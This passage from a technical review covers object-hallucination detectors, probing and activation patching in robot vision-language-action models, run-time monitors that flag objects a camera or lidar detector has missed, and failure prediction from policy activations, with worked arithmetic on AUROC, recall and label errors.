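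The last column comes from a removal test on one of the six models. Chen and colleagues took objects named in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, deleted all the sentences before them and recomputed the detectors' scores. Four of the five internal detectors rated the objects as less suspicious, although the image hadn't changed. Deleting the sentences moved the object's name earlier in the caption, but it also removed information about the image. So in a second version they replaced the sentences with text that contained nothing about the image, which kept the name late in the caption. Any part of the drop in suspicion that appeared only after deletion must come from position.

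They then kept the same captions but replaced the photographs with a blank grey image. A detector that depends on the image should fall to chance. Internal Confidence did, but SVAR and PAS barely changed on this model. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, phantom objects moved towards the start of the captions, and SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance.

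Internal signals can still be useful. Internal Confidence uses only the image patches, so position can't affect it, although its average AUROC is lower than the position rule's. On the same model, combining the position rule with all the other detectors, including two that use only output probabilities, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89, but adding only SVAR and PAS brought no useful gain.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) is more thorough and models the shortcut separately. It first shows how position in the caption misled earlier work, which had found that models attend more to the image when naming real objects than when naming phantom ones. Attention to the image declines over the course of a caption. Suppose it is 0.30 early and 0.10 later for real objects, and slightly higher, 0.32 and 0.12, for phantom objects. If 80 percent of the real objects but only 20 percent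 of the phantom ones come early, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for phantom ones, so real objects seem to get more attention. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox, and Zohrabi and colleagues found it in actual captions.

Their detector has two parts. A network f estimates the probability that an object is real from internal signals, position and repetition. They train it on data in which real and phantom objects are equally common at every combination of position and repetition, so these give nothing away by themselves. A smaller network g estimates the same probability from position and repetition alone, using the natural data. The two combine as

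p(real) = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

For example, if the internal signals suggest a phantom object (f = 0.3) but the name appears early and often (g = 0.9), then p = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79.

*HaloProbe* reached an AUROC of 0.935 on one model. The best earlier figure was 0.902, but Zohrabi and colleagues took it from the rival method's paper, which used different photographs. They also used the detector to remove phantom objects from captions. With the full detector, 19.4 percent of captions still contained a phantom object, compared with 36.1 percent when they left out position and repetition. Much of the benefit therefore still comes from the shortcut, and g would have to be retrained for a model that describes objects in a different order.

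Time in a VLA's episodes plays a role similar to position in a caption. In a pick-and-place task, the gripper is usually empty at the start and holding something midway through, so a probe for "the bowl is in the gripper" could get much of its answer from signals that track progress through the episode. The equivalent of the position rule is a small classifier that receives only the timestep, the arm's position and the instruction. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the activations represent the bowl.

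### Information the robot has but doesn't follow

A readout may follow its object perfectly yet have no connection to the arm's movements. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Encoded but Not in Control*, where they changed the instruction but kept the scene the same. In LIBERO-Object, one of LIBERO's task sets, the robot might see ketchup, milk and four other groceries. The robot had learned to pick up the ketchup in this scene, but the new instruction was to pick up the milk, which was visible and within reach.

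The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. The table shows which object the robot approached or tried to pick up.

| Setting | Model | Newly instructed object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
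| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet linear probes on the two VLAs recovered the newly instructed object with almost perfect accuracy. Instructions did affect the models' behavior. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on another set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, fell from 98.0 to 11.7 percent. Grant and colleagues found a similar gap when they instructed π0.5 not to do a task; it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

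The probing half of this result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read the average of the instruction's tokens and the instruction contains the object's name. The same sentence about milk recurs across several scenes, so the probes would probably have done just as well on a control task that gave each name a random label. Jiang and colleagues say that the probes don't establish whether the model uses the information, or whether it has linked the name to the right object in the image.

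This result shows that a model can contain a fact in a form that a linear probe can read and still act against it. It doesn't show how often this happens with the presence of an object such as a cup, because every object stayed in view and only the instruction changed. The gap between what a probe can read and what the robot uses may be smaller for objects, because information about them arrives through the image. By Jiang and colleagues' attention-based measure, the instruction tokens supplied only 26 to 28 percent of the input to π0.5's movements in LIBERO and about 10 percent on the real robot. But a cup that isn't the target could still be easy to decode and have no effect on the arm's path.

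### Copying activations from one run into another

The direct way to find out is to change the activations. The simplest change for a linear probe is to remove the direction it reads,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

where u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Afterwards the probe gives the same score for every frame. If the arm still behaves as before, the robot doesn't depend on that direction, at least in those situations.

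A richer method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which copies activations from another run of the same model. The values then come from a real input, so they are less likely to break the network than arbitrary ones. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes more than 775,000 such interventions on three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. All three generate movements with an action expert, which reads the activations of the vision-language part. One intervention works like this:

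1. Run the model on a scene with an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction to pick up the apple. The planned path goes left.
2. Run it on a donor input, for example the same scene with the instruction to pick up the banana. Save the activations at one layer, for a chosen group of tokens.
3. Run the first input again with the same random noise. At the chosen layer and tokens, overwrite the activations with the saved ones. Let the network compute everything after that as usual.
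4. Measure how far the planned path has moved.

The measure is

E = (patched − original)·(reference − original) / |reference − original|²

where each term is a path, written as a list of positions, and the reference is the path to the banana in the original scene. If the original path ends 10 cm to the left of the middle, the reference 10 cm to the right and the patched path 4 cm to the right, then, counting only these end points, E = 14/20 = 0.7. A value of 0 means no shift towards the banana, and 1 means the whole distance.

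If the path moves right, the copied activations might have carried either the word "banana" or the location "right". To tell these apart, the researchers used three kinds of donor. The table shows where the arm should reach in the original scene, depending on what the copied activations carry.

| Donor input | Layout of the scene | Requested object | Target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, "pick up the banana" | Right | Right | Left |
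| Same scene, "pick up the banana" | Left | Right | Right |
| Objects swapped, "pick up the apple" | Right | Left | Right |

Each column has a different pattern, so testing the same layer and tokens with all three donors shows which kind of information they carry.

In the early layers, the image tokens carried the layout. Patching the more influential camera moved the path almost all the way, with E close to 1. The token for the object's name identified the requested object. Deeper in the network, the target location appeared at the text tokens. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens kept 89 percent of the effect of patching all the text: the object's name, the full stop after the instruction, and the words "The" and "the" in the text that followed. In π0.5, the location was also present at the image tokens, which in that model can receive information from the instruction.

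The action expert got most of this information from one to three neighbouring layers. In MolmoBot, replacing what it received from layer 24 alone gave an E above 0.5, and replacing three layers around it gave nearly 0.7. The researchers also trained a MolmoBot whose action expert could read only layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7 percent of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9 percent for the original. When they adapted the original model to read a single layer, it reached 44.5 percent with layer 24 and 17.8 percent with layer 12.

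The usual practice of training a probe on every layer and keeping the most accurate one can select a layer that hardly affects the arm's movement. In MolmoAct2, patching layers 27 to 35 moved the path by less than a thousandth of the distance, though a probe might decode the apple's location from those layers very well. It is safer to find the layers that affect the movement first and then choose the best probe among those.

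π0.5 does respond to the object's name in these experiments, although it mostly ignored a changed name in those of Jiang and colleagues. The training data may explain the difference. In LIBERO each scene comes with a fixed task, so a model can learn to do without the name. Causal results for one version of a model may therefore not hold for another version trained on different data.

The study covers only 13 pairs of objects, two locations and the first moment of each episode, and every scene contains both objects. A matching experiment for a cup in the arm's way would copy image activations from a scene without the cup into a run where the cup is present. If the arm then planned a path through the cup, that would show that the activations they replaced normally make the arm go around it.

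### Replacing the activations for a whole episode

A shift in the planned path at the first step doesn't show that the physical scene will change. Jeong and colleagues use a stricter definition of steering a VLA, in which the change to the activations must alter the movement so that the physical scene develops as intended. Grant and colleagues came closer to this by replacing activations at every timestep as the robot continued to act. They recorded the activations from a run of one task and injected them into the action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction.

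In simulation, π0.5 followed the path for the recorded task rather than the current task 99.6 percent of the time, excluding near-ties. The effect was much weaker in two other VLAs, at 52.1 percent for SmolVLA and 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, using one task with toy blocks and another with a plush toy. When they injected activations from the blocks task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction named the plush toy. When they injected activations from the plush toy task and the instruction named the blocks, it went for the plush toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm went for the object the instruction didn't name in one of 48 runs with random changes to the activations, and never without injection.

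Then they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording and closed on empty air or whatever stood there. So the injected activations encoded a location in the workspace rather than "the block, wherever it is". A probe trained to detect the block from these layers might actually detect where the arm is about to go, and it could keep reporting a block after someone has taken it away. Without injection, the arm went to the moved object, so information about the object's position must reach the movement by some route.

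### The closest evidence on object presence

The best causal evidence about whether a model represents an object as present comes from models that answer questions, not from robots. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five such models whether a picture contained an object that was absent but often appears with the objects shown. The models wrongly answered "yes" in about 13 to 16 percent of cases.

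For each question, one study added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce the model to guessing, then restored one component at a time to its value from the clean run and measured how far the answer recovered. This separated components that mattered more when the model was right from those that mattered more when it reported an object that wasn't there. Turning down the second group cut wrong "yes" answers by 40 to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Turning down randomly chosen components didn't help. Switching off the first group reduced accuracy to chance.

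A model's answer about whether an object exists can therefore depend on identifiable activations, but it is not yet known whether a VLA's movements do too. A readout can accurately show what the model uses and still be wrong about the scene, because when a model was wrong, the components that normally support correct answers also pushed it towards the phantom object. Changing a single direction in the activations also worked less well than turning down whole components. If removing a probe's direction has no effect on the arm, the information may have reached the arm through other directions.

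### Tests to run before relying on a readout

1. **Simple baselines.** On held-out scenes, the probe should clearly beat a constant answer and a classifier that receives only the timestep, the arm's position and the instruction. If scenes recur between training and test data, it should also do much better on the real labels than on random ones.
2. **Paired scenes.** Adding or removing the cup should change the score, and adding or removing something else should not.
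3. **Blank image.** With the camera image replaced by plain grey, the readout should no longer be able to tell frames with a cup from frames without one.
4. **A change to the activations.** If anyone is going to infer the robot's behaviour from the readout, changing what it reads should change the movement in the expected way. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists useful comparisons: no change at all, a random change and a change aimed at the wrong target. The intended change should also leave unrelated information alone.
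5. **Other moments and other versions.** The results should hold while the arm is grasping and carrying as well as in the first frame, and the builder should repeat the tests whenever someone retrains the robot's model.

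## Detecting objects that an object detector has missed

A cup probe covers only cups, but engineers usually want a monitor that raises an alarm when the detector misses any object it should have reported. Most research on such monitors concerns self-driving cars, where the objects are vehicles, people and traffic signs. The methods also work for a detector in a kitchen, since they need only the detector's activations and a set of labelled frames.

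### Why the detector's confidence is not enough

When a detector proposes no box for a cup, it produces no confidence score for the cup that a monitor could check. A score of 0.98 for a bowl in the same scene can't be used to determine whether the detector missed the cup.

If the detector proposes a box for the cup but scores it too low, lowering the threshold would recover the detection. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, examined this option for a traffic-sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25 percent of the signs in a Belgian test set. It missed 50 percent when they added simulated rain to the images and 60 percent when they added simulated fog. To bring the miss rate back to about 25 percent in rain or fog, they would have had to accept every box the detector proposed.

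They looked at the feature maps instead. When the detector missed a sign, some regions of its feature maps were usually still strongly active, and one of them often lay where the sign was. Their monitor uses this as follows:

1. It takes one feature map, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, keeps the highest activation across all channels in each cell, and marks the cells above a cutoff.
2. It draws a box around each group of marked cells, looking only at parts of the image where the detector has reported nothing.
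3. For each of these regions it collects the highest activation in each of 4,640 channels, taken from 33 feature maps.
4. A small classifier decides from these 4,640 numbers whether the region is a missed sign or an "imposter", meaning something else that activates the network.

When the monitor was set to catch 80 percent of the missed signs, 90 percent of its alarms on the Belgian images were correct. On German images, which neither network had seen in training, its precision was 91 percent. Two alternatives that classified the image content of the detector's rejected boxes had precisions of 29 and 49 percent on the Belgian images. Fog reduced the monitor's precision on the Belgian images to 76.5 percent.

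Rahman and colleagues compute their 80 percent recall only over active regions, so it excludes missed signs that left no active region. However, their alarm includes a location, while most later monitors only score the whole frame.

### The standard recipe

A year later, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, reduced each channel of a detector's last backbone layer to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. (The backbone is the part of a detector that computes feature maps, before the part that draws boxes.) A small classifier then predicted from these numbers whether the detector was doing badly on the frame. Monitors since then have mostly followed the same plan, with a different label:

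1. Train the detector and freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled frames that it did not train on. On its own training frames it would miss unusually few objects, and the monitor would have little to learn from.
3. Match the detector's boxes to the annotated objects. The usual criterion is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common minimum is 0.5.
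4. Label the frame "error" if any annotated object has no matching box, and "no error" otherwise.
5. Record the activations and pool them, which means replacing each channel's grid by one or a few numbers. A layer with 256 channels of 100 by 100 cells shrinks from 2.56 million numbers to 256 if only the means remain.
6. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the pooled activations, and choose its alarm threshold on separate recordings.

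The 2020 monitor used a different label in step 4, counting a frame as a failure if the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on that frame was low. Average precision summarises, for one class of object, how many of the objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are wrong, and mAP is the mean over the classes. Suppose a frame contains nine cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds the pedestrian and eight of the cars, with no false detections. Average precision is 1.0 for pedestrians and 8/9, or 0.89, for cars. The mAP is 0.94, so the frame counts as a success even if the missed car is directly ahead. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in support of labelling a frame by whether it contains a missed object.

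The mAP label also does not distinguish missed objects from phantom objects or badly placed boxes. Rahman and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile, so the same share of frames counts as failures however good the detector is. Such a label is acceptable for a monitor of general quality, but not for one that should react to a single missing pedestrian.

### Monitors for camera detectors

Earlier camera monitors mostly used the last backbone layer. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) asked which layers a monitor should use. Layer Feature Attention (LFA) averages each channel at four depths of the backbone and uses a small transformer to learn how much weight to give each depth.

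They tested it on two sets of driving images, KITTI and the larger and more varied BDD100K, with two detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while DETR is built on a transformer. They compared LFA with three other monitors. One, which they describe as using only the detector's confidence scores, was compared alongside another that used the last layer. The third followed Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, and set the weaker activations in the last layer to zero first. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC and then the share of error frames that the monitor failed to flag.

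| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, weak activations removed | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 / 18% | 0.891 / 6% | 0.887 / 6% | 0.912 / 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 / 31% | 0.793 / 20% | 0.772 / 46% | 0.842 / 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 / 42% | 0.774 / 33% | 0.770 / 39% | 0.805 / 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 / 17% | 0.697 / 4% | 0.699 / 7% | 0.716 / 3% |

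LFA has the highest AUROC in every row. Much of the gain comes from using several layers. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a version that weighted all four layers equally already reached an AUROC of 0.820.

The first row shows why AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. Out of 1,000 error frames, LFA would miss 210 and the last-layer monitor about 60. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a robot uses only one. LFA's threshold was stricter. The published recall and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) imply that about 98 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 96 percent for the last-layer monitor. A lower threshold might well have removed LFA's disadvantage, so a fair comparison would set both monitors to the same recall or the same false-alarm rate.

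Another explanation from Keser and Knoll, that error frames are rare because DETR makes few errors on KITTI, seems inconsistent with their own figures. With an AUROC of 0.891 and a recall of 94 percent, the last-layer monitor must raise an alarm on at least 5 percent of the good frames. Yet these false alarms make up only about 4 percent of all its alarms. Both can be true only if at least 59 percent of the frames are error frames, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would be right at least that often.

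The monitor that uses only confidence scores does surprisingly well too. On BDD100K with DETR, its AUROC is higher than that of both last-layer monitors and less than one point below LFA's. The missed object has no score, but the scores of the other boxes can still indicate what sort of frame it is.

The best result for a camera detector comes from adding a second network. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to detect when the detector YOLOv8 misses a person. They ran each photograph through two frozen networks, YOLOv8 itself and DINO, which is a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled pictures. Two small encoders turn each network's activations into a vector of 64 numbers. Training pushes the two vectors to point in the same direction when YOLOv8 has found everyone, and in different directions when it has missed someone.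 The monitor's score is the cosine of the angle between them.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929 on 2,693 photographs. Three other methods, which only measured how unusual YOLOv8's activations were, scored between 0.525 and 0.543, close to guessing. When Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5 percent of the good photographs, YOLOv8 found 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs that remained, up from 64.3 percent in the full set. The figure rises because the monitor sets aside photographs where YOLOv8 does badly, but it doesn't find the people YOLOv8 missed, so a robot still needs a way to respond when a photograph is rejected. The robot also has to run a second large network on every frame the monitor checks.

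### Lidar detectors and the definition of a miss

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, most of which lie close to the sensor. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the last-layer activations in their lidar detectors were above zero. They suspected that earlier layers, which have a finer grid, would be more useful. On nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, a monitor using the middle layer of the CenterPoint detector reached an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.892 for the last layer. Reducing each channel to its mean, maximum and standard deviation gave only 0.732.

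The monitor has an AUROC of 0.933, but most of the frames it clears may still contain a miss. A frame counted as an error if any object around the car lacked a box with an overlap of at least 0.7. With that overlap rule and no limit on area, 98 percent of nuScenes frames are errors. At its standard threshold, the monitor caught 90.6 percent of the error frames and cleared 79.5 percent of the good ones. If 98 in every 100 frames are errors, it clears about nine error frames and one or two good ones, so about 85 percent of the frames it clears contain a miss.

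Later monitors therefore check only the area near the car. The table compares three monitors from the same group, all for CenterPoint on nuScenes.

| Monitor | What makes a frame an error | Share of error frames | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene (2024) | Any object without a box that overlaps it by 0.7 | 98% | 0.933 |
| Near the car (2024) | The same, within an ellipse 50 m long and 20 m wide | 75% | 0.809 |
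| TRIM (2026) | A road user in a strip 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead, with no box within 3 m | 15% | 0.704 |

The drop in AUROC does not come from the definition of a miss alone, because the monitors also differ. The first two use whole feature maps, while TRIM uses pooled statistics. But the definition does affect AUROC, since when Yatbaz and colleagues varied TRIM's 3-metre limit between 1 and 4 metres, AUROC rose as the limit became stricter. AUROCs for missed objects are therefore comparable only between papers that define a miss in the same way.

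### TRIM: adding a short history

Objects often disappear from a detector's output gradually, for instance as a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) used a sliding window of camera frames because judging each frame separately could raise false alarms. TRIM applies the same idea to missed objects in lidar data.

For every channel, TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early and a middle layer with 128 and 256 channels, which gives 5 × 384 = 1,920 numbers per frame. A small convolutional network takes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame. Reducing each channel to five statistics loses information, but it makes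 using several frames practical. The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes, chose its settings on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. Adding the history raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall from 0.818 to 0.759. The versions with and without the history used the same features, scenes and training settings, so the improvement comes from the history, but it is small. The AUROC on the 140 validation scenes was 0.736, so changing the set of scenes changed the result more than adding the history did. Windows of two to eight frames all gave nearly the same AUROC.

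Two comparison methods used only the detector's confidence. One treated a frame as suspicious when its highest score was low, and reached an AUROC of 0.436. The other averaged over four frames and reached 0.423. Both are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so frames with a high top score were slightly more likely to have a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because error frames tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest score.

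What would TRIM's alarms be worth to a driver? At the 95 percent recall discussed in the first section, only about 18 percent of them are correct, and lower settings do slightly better. Each row of the table applies the recall to the 918 error frames in the test set and the false-alarm rate to the 5,101 good ones:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of silent frames with a miss |
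|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 4% |

The detector misses at least one object in 15 percent of frames. Even at 50 percent recall, a frame that TRIM flags is not quite twice as likely as a random frame to contain a miss. The absence of a flag is more informative. At 95 percent recall, only 4 percent of unflagged frames contain a miss, but TRIM leaves just 21 percent of frames unflagged.

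At two frames per second, the 95 percent setting would produce about three alarms every two seconds. The 50 percent setting would produce roughly one every two seconds and miss half the error frames. Both rates are too high for alerting a driver or triggering the brakes. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as one low-compute signal among several rather than as an alarm by itself.

### Which object, where, and does it matter?

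After a correct alarm for a frame, the robot can stop or slow down, but the alarm doesn't indicate where it should look again. At the kitchen table, the missed object might be the cup behind the bowl or a spoon at the far edge.

Some monitors do show where the missed object is. Besides the traffic-sign monitor, the survey by Rahman and colleagues describes an obstacle-avoidance monitor, tested indoors and outdoors, that marks the image patches where a robot's perception has missed an obstacle. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that predicts individual missed objects without access to the detector's activations.

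Another approach compares the detector's outputs with each other. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) track each detected car from frame to frame. If the tracker predicts a car where the detector reports none, they treat it as a possible miss. They also look for cars detected in only one of a stereo camera's two images. Many of these candidates are wrong, because trackers drift and detectors sometimes report phantom cars, so a classifier filters them using 11 or 12 simple measurements, such as the candidate's size and how many other boxes overlap it. On KITTI, the filter raised the average precision of the tracker's candidates from 0.65 to 0.87 for a weaker detector and from 0.87 to 0.94 for a stronger one. Each alarm includes a box around the missing car, but the detector must have found the car at least once, in an earlier frame or in the other camera. In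 one of the paper's examples, a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector first finds it ten frames late. Tracking cannot catch such a miss, but a monitor that uses activations might.

Whether a missed object matters depends on what the robot is about to do, which an ellipse or a strip in front of the car only roughly approximates. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the planner, the program that chooses the car's path. It adds hypothetical objects to the scene to find where a missed object would change the plan, then checks those areas of the image again. In 928 nuScenes frames that required braking, the first list of detections contained the object that made braking necessary 84.8 percent of the time, and the extra checks raised this to 92.3 percent. With the car's speed doubled, more objects make braking necessary, and the extra checks raised the figure from 71.6 to 88.7 percent. The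 method found between 24 and 45 percent of all the pedestrians and cyclists missing from the first list, depending on the dataset.

### A monitor may be reading the difficulty of the scene

Crowded frames are more likely to contain a miss for a purely arithmetical reason. If a detector misses each object with probability m, independently of the others, a frame with n objects contains at least one miss with probability

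1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a detector misses each object independently with probability m = 0.02, it misses at least one object in about 10 percent of scenes with 5 objects and 45 percent of scenes with 30. A monitor that only estimated the number of objects would therefore get a fairly good AUROC at predicting whether a scene contains a miss, without any information about which objects the detector missed.

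The 2020 study by Rahman and colleagues contains the best direct evidence on this. They also trained monitors on features from a separate network that recognises types of places and has no connection to the detector. On KITTI, these monitors reached AUROCs of 0.799 and 0.823 for two versions of the detector, compared with 0.902 and 0.846 for the detector's own activations. A simple count of the detector's boxes scores 0.872 and 0.890 if fewer boxes are taken to predict worse performance, which beats the place features for both versions and the activations for the second. The study reported 0.128 and 0.110 for the count because it assumed the opposite, that the detector would do worse on crowded frames. On BDD100K, the reversed count reaches only about 0.63, while the activations reach 0.820 and 0.795.

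Error frames seem to have more objects in TRIM, but here they had fewer boxes, probably because the frames were labeled differently. One miss lowers a frame's mAP much more when the frame has two cars than when it has twenty, but both frames are errors under the "any miss" rule. A builder should therefore try the box count in both directions as a baseline.

TRIM's forecasts also fit the idea that it partly detects how difficult a scene is. When Yatbaz and colleagues trained a version with three layers to predict misses in later frames, the AUROC was 0.697 half a second ahead and 0.668 at 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.692 for the current frame. A trace of one missed cyclist should fade faster than that, whereas a busy street stays busy for several seconds. They note that the misses themselves may also last several seconds, which could explain the result too.

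The difficulty of the photographs only partly explains the monitor's results. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier on DINO's features alone, using the same labels as for their full monitor. When they used this classifier to reject photographs, the share of people that YOLOv8 found rose from 64.3 to 69.1 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the full monitor. The detector's activations therefore added a good deal to the information in DINO's features.

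Other misses are hard to capture with a description of the whole scene. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted artificial objects at random places in street images and tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. No scene was hardest overall, and whether the detector overlooked an object depended mainly on the object's position in the scene. Averaging a feature map over all its cells removes this positional information.

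A monitor that detects difficulty can still be useful if the response to an alarm is to drive more slowly, but it can't help a robot decide whether to look behind the bowl. The paired-scene test for shortcuts can distinguish a monitor that detects difficulty from one that detects missed objects. The test removes the missed object from a frame and leaves everything else alone, so the frame is now free of errors but just as crowded. With lidar, a rough version only requires deleting the points inside the object's annotated box. If the monitor's score barely changes, it was responding to crowding rather than to the missed object.

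### When the labels themselves miss objects

All these scores are computed as if the annotations were complete, but the annotations miss many objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people reannotate four standard datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The number of annotated objects rose by 60 percent in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 40 percent in COCO, the source of Zimmermann and colleagues' photographs.

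Most of the additions are small, hidden or tightly packed objects, and on KITTI some lie in regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". The added objects amount to 57.4 percent of KITTI's original total, or 2.4 percent when counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found at least 18 percent missing or inaccurate annotations for pedestrians in KITTI.

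If the detector misses an object that the annotators missed too, the frame counts as good and a correct alarm counts as false. Suppose the detector misses an object in 200 of 1,000 frames, and in 50 of those the object has no annotation. A monitor raises an alarm on 160 of the 200, including 40 of those 50, and on 160 of the 800 good frames. Half of its 320 alarms are correct, but only 120, or 37.5 percent, count as correct under the labels. The measured false-alarm rate rises from 20 to 23.5 percent, while recall stays at 80 percent. Training on the same labels also teaches the monitor not to raise alarms for the kind of object that annotators overlook.

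When the detector finds an unlabelled object, the mAP label counts it as a phantom object, which can turn a good frame into a failure, but the "any miss" label does not change. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms from KITTI, one with unannotated distant vehicles and one with an unannotated bicycle. The detector had found the vehicles and the bicycle, so with complete annotations both frames would still count as good and both alarms would still be false. Keser and Knoll suggest instead that LFA may have picked up real gaps in perception.

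A builder can avoid much of the problem by ignoring objects below a minimum size in both training and testing. For the rest, someone has to look at the frames, starting with the false alarms the monitor is most confident about. The semi-automatic method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* missed up to 66 percent of the label errors, so software can't yet replace that work.

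## Predicting task failure from a robot policy's activations

A monitor that predicts whether a robot will fail its task needs only one label per run, "succeeded" or "failed", whereas the monitors for missed objects need an annotated box for every object in every training frame. Nobody has to decide in advance which objects matter, which suits VLAs because they have no object list to check and carry out many tasks with different objects. More detailed labels are also getting cheaper. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Gemini to mark, from videos of their robot's runs, when each failure began and what kind it was, for about one cent per failed run.

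The drawback is that the alarm doesn't identify the cause of the predicted failure. Suppose the robot at the kitchen table is about to fail to lift the bowl. Its activations may not represent the cup in the way, or its gripper may be slipping off the bowl's rim. Either problem can raise the same score, but the robot should look again from another angle if it missed the cup, and open the gripper and retry if it is losing its grip.

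### From hidden state to risk score

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built the monitor that later researchers most often use for comparison. It works on a policy, meaning the network that chooses the robot's movements, and here the policy is a VLA:

1. Each time the VLA plans a movement, the monitor takes the activations of the last layer, just before the model turns them into an action, and reduces them to one vector, for example by averaging.
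2. A network with two layers turns this vector into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor adds the number to the sum of all the earlier ones. This running sum is the risk score.
4. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that changes over the course of the run.

If the network outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 at the first five steps, the risk scores are the running totals 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9. Training raises the score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 without summing. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

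For most of the simulated tests, Gu and colleagues ran three VLAs on LIBERO-10, the ten longest LIBERO tasks, and held three tasks out of training. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and run length alone would identify them perfectly. To prevent this, they scored each run only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task. On a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and again held out three tasks. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones. The comparison method involves no training and only measures whether the current activations are closer to those of failed or successful runs.

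| Policy and test | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Nearest runs, seen | Nearest runs, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.846 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.703 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.802 | 0.595 |

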